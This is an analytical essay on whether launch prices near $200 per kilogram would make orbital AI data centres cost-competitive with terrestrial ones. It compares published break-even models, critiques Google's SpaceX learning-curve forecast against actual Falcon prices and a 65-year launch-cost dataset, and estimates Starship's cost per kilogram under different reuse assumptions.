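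The spacecraft cost of $8 million per megawatt is the weakest number in the model, as Harper more or less acknowledges, because no such spacecraft has been built and there is no industry benchmark for one. If the spacecraft cost $4 million per megawatt, the reference design would break even at a launch price of $145–242 per kilogram. At $12 million, the break-even price would be at most $48 per kilogram. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts satellite hardware at $22 per watt today, or $22 million per megawatt. At that price, Harper's design would cost more than the building even if launch were free.

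Futurum's analysts treat a launch price of $200 per kilogram as necessary but not sufficient. In their model, hardware costs also have to fall to $11 per watt, and satellites have to supply 80 watts per kilogram instead of 40. At $200 per kilogram and 40 watts per kilogram, launch adds only $5 per watt, less than a quarter of the present hardware cost, so reducing the cost of satellites would then save more than reducing launch costs further.

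Turyshev avoids a separate guess about the spacecraft by setting a budget for both:

(launch price + build cost per kg) × mass per kilowatt ≤ cost of infrastructure on Earth

Turyshev uses a cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing for infrastructure on Earth, excluding servers. At 40 kg per kilowatt, that gives a budget of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, later quoted the same range as a budget for building the spacecraft alone, which makes the target look easier to meet than it is because launch is left out.

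At this weight, Harper's $8 million per megawatt equals $200 per kilogram. Subtracting it leaves $50 to $800 per kilogram for launch. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would therefore break even where infrastructure on Earth costs $16,000 per kilowatt, which is somewhat above Harper's typical range but well within Turyshev's. The same budget must also cover ground links and operations, and each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on them reduces the amount left for launch by $25 per kilogram.

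Both comparisons leave out the electricity a data centre on Earth has to buy, which makes orbit look less competitive. They also make no adjustment for lifespan, which makes orbit look more competitive, because a satellite lasts about five years and a building can last for decades.

### The cost over five years

Forethought's model estimates the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years, with the same $25.6 billion of computer hardware in every case. The estimate for Earth includes energy, staff, maintenance and taxes, and spreads the cost of buildings over 20 years. The estimate for orbit counts the full cost of the satellites within the five years.

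| Scenario | Total ($ billion) | Without computer hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, off the grid, solar and gas | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Earth, off the grid, full battery backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

Forethought concludes that orbit could reach parity at around $100 per kilogram. It has no scenario for $200, but a straight line between its $100 and $250 cases gives a cost of about $44 billion, more than any of the three options on Earth. This estimate is rough because the orbital scenarios differ in more than launch price. The $100 case also assumes servers 17 per cent lighter than on Earth, and the $50 case 54 per cent lighter, so part of the apparent benefit of cheaper launches comes from lighter servers.

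The $100 case also has little margin, beating the grid-connected data centre by $2.6 billion per gigawatt. One reader of Forethought's report objected that it seems to allow only about $4 per watt for the basic spacecraft, excluding panels, radiators and chips, and that today's suppliers charge about a hundred times as much. That comparison may be harsh, since SpaceX builds satellites far more cheaply than most suppliers. But if the report does allow only $4 per watt, a spacecraft that cost twice as much would add $4 billion per gigawatt, which is more than the entire advantage.

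Harper's satellite is quite different, but it leads to about the same break-even launch price. On Forethought's figures, the grid-connected data centre costs $12 million per megawatt over five years, excluding its computers. Spending $8 million of that on Harper's spacecraft leaves $4 million to launch 41.4 tonnes, or $97 per kilogram. The break-even price is $77 per kilogram against the site with solar and gas, and $215 against the one that relies on batteries. A price of $200 is therefore low enough only against the most expensive option on Earth.

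Forethought also compares the power supplies alone. To deliver one kilowatt continuously for five years, a solar array like those planned for the next Starlink generation would weigh 17.56 kg and cost $1,198 to make. An equivalent off-grid solar and gas plant would cost $5,590. The break-even launch price is therefore (5,590 − 1,198) ÷ 17.56, or $250 per kilogram. Against the cheapest power stations on Earth, it is about $50 per kilogram. This comparison is fairer than Google's in that it includes the price of the panels, but it leaves out the radiators and the rest of the satellite.

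### How $200 does on each test

| What has to break even | Estimate | Launch price ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with the rest of the spacecraft | Harper, all three designs | 103–376 |
| Launch with the electricity bill | Google's Starlink proxy | 140–740 |
| Launch with the electricity bill | Harper's reference weight | 69–362 |
| Solar array and launch with off-grid solar and gas | Forethought | 250 |
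| Spacecraft and launch with a building | Harper, reference design | 48–145 |
| Whole system with a data centre on Earth | Forethought | about 100 |

Google's modest claim holds up well. At $3,600 per kilogram, the figure its researchers use for today's price, launching a gigawatt of Harper's satellites would cost about $149 billion, nearly six times as much as the computers on board. At $200 it would cost $8.3 billion, about a third as much as the computers. Launching a gigawatt of Elon Musk's lighter satellites at that price would cost $2 billion, which *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes as modest beside the capital cost of an AI data centre on Earth. An expense of that size can make a project unattractive, but it no longer rules it out by itself. The $200 threshold is approximate, and $300 would do nearly as well.

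At $200 per kilogram, whether orbital computing passes the electricity test depends on the local price of power and the weight of the satellite. In the full comparison, $200 is about twice the launch price needed to compete with data centres on Earth.

### What a lighter satellite would change

Halving a satellite's weight doubles its break-even launch price per kilogram, since the launch bill stays the same. Harper's design leaves $4,000 per kilowatt for launch and weighs 41.4 kg per kilowatt, so its break-even price is $97 per kilogram. At 20.7 kg per kilowatt, it would be $193. A price of $200 would therefore be roughly break-even if a complete computing satellite weighed as little for each kilowatt its computers use as a Starlink weighs for each kilowatt its panels produce.

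This assumes that the lighter satellite costs no more to build. Advanced solar arrays and carbon-fibre radiators might well be more expensive, but a simpler design could save material and labour as well as weight, in which case the tolerable launch price would more than double.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one such design, a single long satellite made of a row of panels that combine solar cells, computers and radiators. Heat and electricity would travel only a short distance, which should reduce the pipes and cables needed. Copper cables about half a metre long would connect neighbouring panels at 800 gigabits per second, the rate Google's team reached in each direction with lasers in a bench test. This would replace the lasers and precise formation flying within the cluster, but it would require a larger structure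 that has to unfold in orbit.

SpaceX is also aiming for lower weight. According to Wang and colleagues, its proposed AI satellite would supply 120 kilowatts to its computers. At Musk's ratio of 10 kg per kilowatt, it would weigh 1.2 tonnes, about as much as two current Starlinks, and supply more than four times the power that one Starlink generates. If SpaceX or Google can build such a satellite for $8,000 per kilowatt, launch at $400 per kilogram would be cheap enough. All the designs Harper considers are much heavier per kilowatt, and Turyshev's lower limit for the panels and radiators alone is 22.8 kg per kilowatt.

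### Analysts who expect orbit to stay more expensive

Several consultancies doubt that lower launch prices alone will make orbital computing competitive. BCG estimates that computing in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on Earth today, and expects it still to cost about 1.5 times as much in a decade. Thunder Said Energy puts the cost at about double in *Data centers in space*, and says space debris may be the biggest obstacle because the solar arrays would be so large. Forethought is more optimistic, and expects orbital computing to be competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. Its forecast depends on hardware that nobody has yet produced at the assumed price, so the consultancies' caution is reasonable.

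A kilowatt of capacity in orbit may also deliver less computing than one on the ground. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports telemetry from BUPT-1, a satellite carrying commercial computing hardware, in which heat and available energy limited how much of its capacity it could use. In another of the paper's tests, overheating interrupted an AI model while it was serving requests, so the system had to save and restore its work. A satellite designed around its radiators should do better. But if it ran at full power only 80 per cent of the time, every cost per unit of computing would rise by a quarter.

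The link to the ground also limits what work a satellite can do. A one-megawatt satellite that is busy half the time and exchanges a daily average of 10 gigabits per second with the ground can move about 9 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour it uses. Clouds and gaps between ground stations make that average much harder to achieve than a brief peak. Turyshev therefore thinks orbit could compete for general computing only on jobs that need much calculation but little data transfer, such as large simulations or offline video rendering. Forethought is more hopeful about answering users' queries, but doubts that early systems could train the largest models. Both Harper and Turyshev expect the first good uses to involve data already in space, such as satellite images, where the comparison with a data centre on Earth hardly matters.

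### Waiting for a grid connection

The best argument for paying more for orbital computing is that a company may not be able to get power on Earth when it wants to. Harper cites the International Energy Agency's finding that new grid infrastructure can take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, while a data centre takes one to three. In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait for a grid connection is seven to ten years.

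Data centre buildings are also becoming more expensive. The property firm JLL puts the average cost of a large building at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up from $10.7 million in 2025, according to Harper. In London it is $12 million to $14 million, and liquid cooling adds about 10 per cent. The most expensive London building with liquid cooling would therefore cost about $15.4 million per megawatt before land. This is close to the $16.28 million that Harper's spacecraft and launch would cost at $200 per kilogram, although the building would last much longer.

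SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, argues that orbital data centres would make sense if demand for AI far exceeded what sites on Earth can supply and if radiators, solar arrays and launch also became much cheaper. Bain & Company thinks they could begin to scale in the early 2030s, and that even a small share of computing in orbit could matter strategically if the limits on Earth continue to tighten. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Philip Johnston, the chief executive of the orbital data centre start-up Starcloud, argues that orbit avoids the delays of getting permits on Earth, where even a simple large solar farm can take years to approve in some places. Johnston has an obvious commercial interest in orbital computing, but concedes that it is generally more expensive today, largely because of launch.

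A company facing a long queue for a grid connection can instead generate its own power on the ground. xAI brought its Memphis data centre into operation in 122 days, and reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation there. In Forethought's model, an off-grid site with solar and gas costs slightly less than one connected to the grid. Orbit at $200 per kilogram therefore becomes competitive mainly if gas turbines are also unavailable, and manufacturers do have backlogs of several years. An off-grid site without gas needs enough batteries to last through several cloudy days and costs $42.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than the roughly $44 billion for orbit.

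Launch approvals also limit how quickly computing capacity can be added in orbit. When Forethought published its report, US regulators had approved a total of 145 flights a year from Starship's launch sites. Forethought estimated that these flights could carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year, while forecasts for construction on Earth reach perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030.

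## Why does Google expect prices to fall that far by the mid-2030s?

Google's forecast extends a trend in SpaceX's history. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If that continues, the price will drop below $200 per kilogram around 2035, after SpaceX has launched roughly another 370,000 tonnes. The researchers also estimated Starship's cost from its published specifications and got lower figures.

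Launch prices have fallen over the long run mostly because new rockets replaced old ones. Adjusted for inflation, SpaceX's prices for its existing rockets have barely changed since 2018. The forecast therefore depends on Starship being much cheaper than Falcon, and on SpaceX passing the savings on to customers.

### How a learning curve works

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern, called Wright's law or a learning curve, in many other products. The percentage is called the learning rate. Costs fall because workers get faster with practice, engineers remove waste from the design, and larger output justifies better machinery.

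For launch, the quantity that doubles is the total mass put into orbit:

P = P₀ × (M ÷ M₀)^log₂(1 − r)

P₀ is the starting price and M₀ is the total mass launched by that point. P is the price once the total reaches M, and r is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the exponent, log₂(0.8), is about −0.322. The price falls to 80 per cent of its starting level after the total mass doubles once, 64 per cent after two doublings and about 11 per cent after ten.

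The launch price falls by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles, whether from 400 to 800 tonnes or from 100,000 to 200,000. Each further reduction takes twice as much additional mass as the one before, so a small change in the assumptions can greatly change the mass needed to reach a given price.

### From $1,800 to $200

Google's researchers took their learning rate from SpaceX's prices and launches. Falcon 1, the company's first rocket, cost customers at least $30,000 per kilogram in today's money. When SpaceX introduced Falcon Heavy in February 2018, the lowest price was about $1,800 per kilogram. By then the company had completed fewer than 100 successful launches and put about 400 tonnes into orbit.

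The projection starts from that point. If the price falls 20 per cent each time the mass doubles, a ninefold drop from $1,800 to $200 takes about 9.8 doublings. That many doublings multiply the initial 400 tonnes by about 920, to roughly 368,000 tonnes.

Google's researchers assume that each Starship will carry 200 tonnes, so this comes to some 1,800 launches, or about 180 a year for ten years. They call the target ambitious but well below the launch rates SpaceX has said it is aiming for. SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, according to the May 2026 version of its prospectus, but those flights carried 2,213 tonnes altogether, or 13 tonnes each. The 200-tonne payload is SpaceX's design target for a later version of Starship. With the 100 tonnes planned for the current version, SpaceX would need about 370 launches a year.

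The average also doesn't show how quickly launches would have to increase. SpaceX's annual mass to orbit grew by 40 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. It would have to grow by about 49 per cent every year for the cumulative total to reach 368,000 tonnes by the end of 2035. SpaceX would then launch about 120,000 tonnes in 2035 alone, or about 600 full Starships. If growth stayed at 30 per cent, the cumulative total would be about 130,000 tonnes by the end of 2035, and Google's curve would give a price of about $280 per kilogram.

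That slower path would still be useful. The researchers calculate that launching an additional 104,000 tonnes would be enough to reduce the price from $1,800 to $300 per kilogram. Reducing it from $300 to $200 would take another 264,000 tonnes, about two and a half times as much. Since $300 would also pass Google's electricity comparison, the tonnage launched could fall far short of the forecast's target and the forecast could still be roughly right that launch would no longer be prohibitive.

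### How much the assumptions matter

Google's researchers put the learning rate at between about 18 and 24 per cent, depending on the source of the prices and on whether the curve begins with Falcon 1, Falcon 9 or the reusable Falcon 9. Over ten doublings, that difference is large, because reaching the same price requires launching more than eight times as much mass at 18 per cent as at 24.

The table applies the same formula with one or two inputs changed. Only the first row is Google's case.

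| Starting point and learning rate | Total mass when the price reaches $200 (tonnes) | 200-tonne launches a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes, 20% | 370,000 | 180 |
| Same start, 18% | 860,000 | 430 |
| Same start, 24% | 103,000 | 51 |
| $2,350 at 400 tonnes, 20% | 840,000 | 420 |
| $1,800 at 7,400 tonnes, 20% | 6.8 million | 3,400 |
| $1,520 at 7,400 tonnes, 20% | 4.0 million | 2,000 |
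| $3,600 at 7,400 tonnes, 20% | 59 million | 29,000 |

The $2,350 figure comes from Jones, Arredondo and colleagues at The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space. They list Falcon Heavy at $90 million if SpaceX recovers the boosters and $150 million if it discards the whole rocket. Dividing both prices by a load of 64 tonnes, they get $1,400 and $2,350 per kilogram. But Falcon Heavy can lift 64 tonnes only when SpaceX recovers nothing, so only the $2,350 figure uses a price and load from the same flight. Google's $1,800 is about $1,400 in 2018 dollars adjusted for inflation, so it presumably has the same mismatch. Correcting the mismatch more than doubles the mass required.

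The starting mass matters even more. The last three rows start from 7,400 tonnes, the mass SpaceX had launched by the end of March 2026. Fortune (2026) gives that figure in a sentence about the years since 2023, but SpaceX's own numbers from January 2023 to March 2026 add up to only 5,678 tonnes, so 7,400 is presumably the total since the company's first launch. That total is 18.5 times the 400 tonnes that Google's projection starts from, so if the price is still $1,800 at 7,400 tonnes, the mass needed to reach $200 is also 18.5 times as large.

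The last row starts from $3,600, the figure Google's researchers use for the price customers pay today. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the price would fall from there to $200 only after 59 million tonnes had been launched, and nobody is going to launch that much by 2035.

### What Falcon prices have done since 2018

Starting the curve at 400 or 7,400 tonnes would make little difference if prices had followed it in between, because both points would lie on it. The total mass SpaceX had launched doubled about 4.2 times between February 2018 and March 2026, so with a 20 per cent price drop per doubling, Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kilogram should have fallen to about $700.

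Falcon Heavy's advertised price was $90 million in 2018 and has since risen to $97 million. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so the real price fell by perhaps 14 per cent, compared with the fall of about 60 per cent that the curve predicts.

Falcon 9 is a cleaner test because it makes nearly all the flights. The table compares its list price with a 20 per cent curve that starts from the 2022 price and the mass launched by the end of that year.

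| Price list | Total mass SpaceX had launched (tonnes) | Falcon 9 list price | Price on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,700 (end of 2022) | $67 million | $67 million |
| 2024 | 2,900 (end of 2023) | $69.75 million | $56 million |
| 2025 | 4,600 (end of 2024) | $70 million | $49 million |
| 2026 | 6,800 (end of 2025) | $74 million | $43 million |

Learning curves describe inflation-adjusted prices, and Falcon 9's inflation-adjusted price has stayed roughly flat while the mass launched quadrupled. Adjusting for inflation would raise the last figure on the curve to only about $48 million.

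Customers with small satellites have done worse. Payload's *SpaceX Increases Rideshare Prices* described an increase in the price of shared flights from $5,500 to $6,500 per kilogram, after a 10 per cent rise the year before. The rate is now $7,000 per kilogram.

Google's curve doesn't show price increases because its researchers plotted the lowest price SpaceX had achieved by each point, so the line can only fall or stay level.

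Another weakness is that more than half of the doublings behind the 20 per cent rate come from SpaceX's first few flights, when the company was moving from a very small rocket to a medium-sized one. A curve that falls by 20 per cent per doubling needs 12.6 doublings to go from $30,000 to $1,800. If it ends at 400 tonnes, it has to begin at about 64 kg. More than seven of the doublings were over by the time SpaceX's total reached ten tonnes, which is less than one Starlink flight carries today.

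### Google's defence of its starting point

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "highly sensitive to chosen initial conditions". They start at Falcon Heavy's introduction because they regard the price of a new vehicle as an inflection point that is "likely tied to some underlying economic reality". Later prices depend on the market, including whether competitors appear. Their aim is to assess what the economics "could theoretically support", not to predict the actual price of a launch.

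SpaceX reportedly spends about $900 per kilogram on a typical Starlink launch, which is not far from the $700 that Google's curve gives for the total mass the company has now launched. The curve may therefore have continued to hold after 2018 for SpaceX's costs rather than its prices.

If the learning curve tracks SpaceX's costs, it predicts the wrong quantity for Google's purposes. The threshold of $200 per kilogram is a price, and SpaceX will charge more than a launch costs it unless something forces its margin to zero. Defending the curve this way also leaves very few data points. If only the prices of newly introduced vehicles are informative, SpaceX has supplied three, for Falcon 1, Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, and the next will be Starship's.

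### Sixty-five years of launches

A month after Google's revision, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) published a much larger study, *From Sputnik to Starship*. They compiled the costs of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025, covering more than 330 rocket configurations and all the major spacefaring countries. They converted every figure to 2024 dollars and to the equivalent cost of reaching low Earth orbit. The average cost fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025.

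Fitting Wright's law to the yearly averages showed that cost fell by 21.2 per cent for each doubling of cumulative payload. That is close to Google's 20 per cent, even though most of the rockets in the dataset are not SpaceX's.

However, the two studies measure slightly different things. Terzi and Nicoli use the cost of building a launch-ready rocket, excluding development, while Google uses prices. For modern rockets, Terzi and Nicoli's figures come mostly from public estimates, which may be closer to list prices than to what a company like SpaceX spends. They also use each rocket's maximum payload, whereas Google's researchers use the payload it actually carried.

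The 21.2 per cent is also an average over very different periods, and over two different ways for costs to fall.

| What Terzi and Nicoli compared | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|
| All rockets, 1960–2025 | 21.2% |
| All rockets, during the Cold War | 17% |
| All rockets, since the Cold War | 44% |
| Each rocket family with itself, whole period | about 6% |
| Each rocket family with itself, since the Cold War | 8% |

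Any forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate the learning rate. For the price to fall from $3,868 to $200, the total mass launched worldwide since 1960 would have to grow about 5,500-fold at a rate of 21.2 per cent, or about 35-fold at 44 per cent. Google's estimate lies between the two only because it combines the slower rate with a low starting price and a small starting mass.

Terzi and Nicoli's forecast is less optimistic than Google's. In their central case, payload grows by about 13 per cent a year and the average cost falls to $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and about $300 by 2040 ($273, according to the University of Cambridge, where Terzi works). That is still above $200 five years after Google expects prices to be below it. The forecast also depends on the faster learning rate seen since 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew. At the slower rate of 21.2 per cent per doubling,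 reaching $273 would take 11 doublings, which is impossible by 2040 at 13 per cent growth.

The economists think their forecast is probably too cautious. When they applied the same method to data up to 2015, it underestimated how far costs would fall by 2025. Payload has also grown by 31 per cent a year since 2020, more than twice as fast as they assume. But in their central case the whole world could launch 9,100 tonnes a year by 2030, whereas on a steady path to Google's 368,000 tonnes, SpaceX alone would be launching over 16,000 tonnes a year by then.

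It is also uncertain whether launching more mass makes launch cheaper. Cumulative payload has grown over time, and Terzi and Nicoli found that a formula using only the calendar year fits the record since 2000 almost as well, explaining 91 per cent of the variation compared with 95 per cent for cumulative payload. If technology improves with time regardless of how much is launched, flying 370,000 tonnes quickly would lower the price by less than the curve implies.

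### Cheaper rockets, or cheaper flights on the same rocket

The most important finding for Google's forecast is the 6 per cent figure, which Terzi and Nicoli got by comparing each family of rockets only with itself. Within a family, experience made flights cheaper, but slowly. They also split the change in average cost into cost changes within families and shifts of payload to cheaper families. Before 1995, all of the decline came from payload shifting to cheaper families, while costs within families rose. Since then both have contributed to the decline, but the shift to cheaper families has contributed more.

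The dataset records costs by rocket configuration, so it may miss savings that a company makes without changing the design. Falcon 9's reported internal cost suggests that such savings can be large. Still, the dataset's general pattern fits the finding by Google's researchers that SpaceX's prices dropped sharply when it introduced Falcon 9 and again with Falcon Heavy.

Tim Harper also stresses these jumps in *The $200/kg Threshold*, which draws on a NASA review of launch costs. Costs fell steeply in the 1960s, barely fell from the 1970s to about 2000, then dropped again with the Falcon rockets. New vehicles don't always lower costs. The review puts the Saturn V Moon rocket at about $5,200 per kilogram in 2018 dollars and its successor, the partly reusable Space Shuttle, at about $61,700. Jones and colleagues put the Saturn V at twice that, but the Shuttle is still far more expensive. The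 Shuttle could carry a crew and bring cargo home, which explains some of the gap, but its standing workforce and the work needed between flights also raised its cost per kilogram.

So a learning curve for the whole industry smooths over a series of sudden price drops. If Falcon Heavy's price fell by 8 per cent with each doubling of the total payload it had launched, the rate for rocket families since the Cold War, going from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram would take 26 doublings and about 34 billion tonnes of payload. SpaceX also can't gain much more by drawing customers away from more expensive rockets, because it already carries about three quarters of the world's payload. The next big price drop therefore has to come from a new vehicle. Google's researchers say the target is unlikely to be met without Starship or something like it, because Falcon's nose fairing is too small to hold enough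 payload.

The total mass Starship has carried will start near zero when it enters service, so the first doublings will come quickly. Terzi and Nicoli put its early cost with full reuse at $1,000 per kilogram. If the cost starts there and falls by 8 per cent with each doubling, it would be about $430 after ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in the mass carried (from 100 tonnes to 100,000, say). To reach $200 by that stage, it would have to start at about $460.

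Most of the fall would then have happened when Starship entered service, before any learning lowered prices further. Whether launch reaches $200/kg by 2035 therefore depends mainly on how well Starship works and how SpaceX prices it. Launching 370,000 tonnes matters less, because a good enough Starship could offer $200/kg long before SpaceX has launched that much, and a disappointing one might never do so.

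### The comparison with solar panels

Google's researchers note that solar panels have kept up a learning rate of about 20 per cent for over 40 years, and cite shipbuilding and aerospace as further precedents. Terzi and Nicoli's figures support the comparison. Solar modules became 20.2 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative installed capacity between 1975 and 2019, and their price fell from $130 per watt in 1975 to $0.31 in 2023. Launch costs fell faster per doubling over a comparable period, but solar became far cheaper overall (a fall of 99.8 per cent, against 85.3 for launch) because the world installed so much more of it.

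This shows that a 20 per cent rate can last for decades in the right conditions, but not that launch meets those conditions. Factories make solar panels in enormous numbers to nearly identical designs, and can test improvements on the next batch. A rocket company makes a few large vehicles and, with full reuse, would make fewer for each tonne it launches, so it would gain its experience mostly from flying and refurbishing them.

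The bigger difference between solar panels and launch is competition. Many manufacturers sell solar panels that buyers can easily swap for one another, so lower costs soon led to lower prices. When one company carries most of the payload, prices can stay flat, as Falcon's list prices have. Solar is also a little convenient as an example, because launch has its own history of stalled learning. From the end of the Apollo programme to the early 1990s, the average cost of launch rose slightly and then stayed level for years.

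Google's projection needs launched mass to double only slightly faster than it has so far. SpaceX completed 4.2 of the 9.8 doublings in about eight years and needs another 5.6 in a little under ten. Although the mass has roughly kept to the schedule so far, the price hasn't.

### Who would buy 370,000 tonnes of launches?

Launch prices can follow the learning curve only if customers buy enough launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues admit that launched mass is unlikely to grow fast enough unless large commercial constellations other than SpaceX's create the demand, and they name machine learning in space as one possible source. The argument is therefore partly circular, because orbital data centres become affordable only after launch prices fall, yet they may be part of the demand needed to lower those prices.

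A mass of 370,000 tonnes is equivalent to about 640,000 Starlink v2 mini satellites, with a combined solar output of 18 gigawatts. SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit in March 2026. Existing uses of space don't require nearly as many satellites as that, and computing is one of the few proposed uses that might.

If customers paid the price the curve gives for each successive tonne, the launches would cost about $108 billion, an average of $292 per kilogram. The same mass would cost $74 billion at $200 per kilogram, so customers would pay about $34 billion extra for buying early. That is a large sum for the launch industry, but not for the AI industry. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt's worth of computer hardware costs $25.6 billion, so the hardware on board such a fleet would cost several times as much as the launches. AI companies could provide the money if they were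 convinced that orbit would eventually be cheaper.

This kind of circular demand can be overcome. Solar power had the same problem, and got through it because some buyers were willing to pay high prices. The first were satellite operators and people in remote places with no grid. Later, governments subsidised panels on ordinary roofs. Orbital computing might find similar early buyers among customers who need to process data already in space, or who cannot get a grid connection on Earth. But those customers would have to buy thousands of tonnes of launch capacity to bring prices down, and nobody has shown that these markets are that big.

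Jones and colleagues are wary for the same reason. They expect very large rockets to depend for now on launching and replacing broadband satellites, and they list orbital data centres among the "more speculative markets", along with space tourism and Mars colonies. They point out that larger vehicles have both succeeded and failed in transport on Earth. Container ships kept growing because cargo in standard boxes arrives steadily and predictably, so a bigger ship lowers the cost of each box. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, lost out when airlines turned to direct routes with smaller, more efficient planes. Rocket payloads are not yet standardised, and launch schedules are much less regular than shipping.

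SpaceX can create launch demand by being its own customer. According to SiliconANGLE, only 10 of its 38 launches in the second quarter of 2026 were for outside customers. Demand from Starlink made Falcon 9 launches routine, and SpaceX's planned AI satellites could do the same for Starship even without orders from Google.

The mass launched would then grow and SpaceX's costs would probably fall with it, but most of those launches would never have a market price. Google would be trying to buy launches from a company that was filling its rockets with its own competing satellites. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a near-monopolist has a strong incentive to charge outside customers more, which reduces how much they launch and slows the fall in costs. Governments may slow that fall too, if they choose their own, more expensive rockets to avoid relying on one American company.

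## What would a Starship launch cost, and what would a customer pay?

If Starship works as planned, a flight could cost SpaceX well under $100 per kilogram, but customers would probably pay several times as much. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the cost would fall below about $60 per kilogram if SpaceX used each part of the rocket ten times. If SpaceX also kept a 75 per cent profit margin, the highest estimate they found, the price would be just under $250 per kilogram.

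The researchers calculated these figures by adding up the expected costs of Starship 4 rather than using the learning curve. Starship 4 is a planned version that would carry 200 tonnes, twice the design load of the version SpaceX is testing now. They took the rocket's size, number of engines and reuse targets from a 2025 post by Elon Musk. For the failure rate and the cost of refurbishing a vehicle between flights, they used figures from Falcon 9, whose refurbishment costs about 1 per cent of the cost of building the vehicle.

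### Adding up the cost of a flight

Google's researchers give their results but not the model behind them. A simple formula reproduces most of the figures:

launch cost per kg = (vehicle cost ÷ uses + refurbishment + propellant) ÷ payload

Google's Suncatcher paper estimates that a Starship launch without any reuse would cost about $460 per kilogram of payload, or $92 million for a full load. Propellant accounts for $8 per kilogram, or $1.6 million, leaving about $90 million for the vehicle. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* also puts the cost of building a Starship at about $90 million.

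The propellant estimate assumes liquid oxygen at $200 a tonne and liquid methane at no more than $700. Starship's engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen with each tonne of methane, so the mixture costs around $310 a tonne, and $1.6 million buys about 5,200 tonnes. That is 26 kg of propellant for every kilogram of payload, and reusing the rocket doesn't reduce the propellant cost.

Refurbishment at 1 per cent adds $0.9 million per flight, and propellant adds $1.6 million. With ten uses, the vehicle itself costs $9 million per flight, which brings the total to $11.5 million, or about $58 per kilogram. With a hundred uses, the formula gives $17 per kilogram, slightly above the study's $15.

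| Uses of each vehicle | 200 t, 1% refurbishment | 200 t, 15% refurbishment | 100 t, 1% refurbishment | 100 t, 15% refurbishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $458 | $458 | $916 | $916 |
| 2 | $238 | $301 | $475 | $601 |
| 5 | $103 | $166 | $205 | $331 |
| 10 | $58 | $121 | $115 | $241 |
| 20 | $35 | $98 | $70 | $196 |
| 100 | $17 | $80 | $34 | $160 |

Flying a vehicle ten times instead of once saves $400 per kilogram, but flying it a hundred times saves only about $40 more. Google's forecast therefore doesn't depend on the hundredfold reuse that SpaceX is aiming for. One Falcon 9 booster has already flown far more than ten times, returning from its 35th flight in June 2026, according to Jones and colleagues. But Starship's upper stage has to survive re-entry from orbit, at a much higher speed than a booster reaches.

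Halving the payload doubles every figure in the table, because a flight costs about the same however much the rocket carries. With ten uses, the cost is $115 per kilogram at 100 tonnes, compared with $58 at 200 tonnes. The cost per kilogram also doubles if a rocket that can carry 200 tonnes launches half empty.

### The work between flights

Google's researchers also tested a refurbishment cost of 15 per cent, and found that launching on a Starship used a hundred times would then cost $38 per kilogram. The formula gives $80, because it includes 15 per cent of $90 million, or $13.5 million, for refurbishment on every flight. It gives $38 only if refurbishment costs about $5 million a flight. The researchers don't explain their calculation, but they may have counted refurbishment on only part of the rocket, since the formula comes close to both $38 and $15 if the percentages apply to about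 a third of the vehicle's value.

Extra flights spread the cost of building the vehicle but not the cost of refurbishing it. If each refurbishment costs 15 per cent as much as building the whole vehicle, the cost per kilogram never falls below about $75, no matter how often the rocket flies.

Jones and colleagues assume a much more expensive flight. In their scenarios, a Starship carries 150 tonnes and flies ten times. Propellant, maintenance, refurbishment, ground support and payload loading together cost 20 or 35 per cent of the rocket's original value per flight, which is $20 million or $35 million for a $100 million rocket. The corresponding costs in the Google-style calculation, refurbishment and propellant, come to $2.5 million a flight.

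| Rocket cost | Running cost per flight | Published cost per kg, first to last flight | Average cost per kg over ten flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $35 million | $900 to $233 | $300 |
| $100 million | $20 million | $800 to $133 | $200 |
| $50 million | $10 million | $733 to $67 | $100 |

The published costs fall because Jones and colleagues charge each flight with the rocket's remaining value, as a kind of insurance against losing it. By the end the rocket has been written off, and the last figure in each range is running cost alone. The averages in the last column spread the cost of the rocket evenly over ten flights, which makes them comparable with Google's $60. (The $733 looks like a mistake, since a $50 million rocket with a $10 million running cost would start at $400.)

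In the middle scenario, launching a kilogram costs SpaceX $200 before it makes any profit. But the 20 per cent figure behind that result has a weak basis. Jones and colleagues derive it in a footnote from Musk's 2020 goal of a $2 million launch and an outside estimate that a Starship might eventually cost $10 million to build. For a $100 million rocket, the same percentage gives a launch cost of $20 million, ten times Musk's goal.

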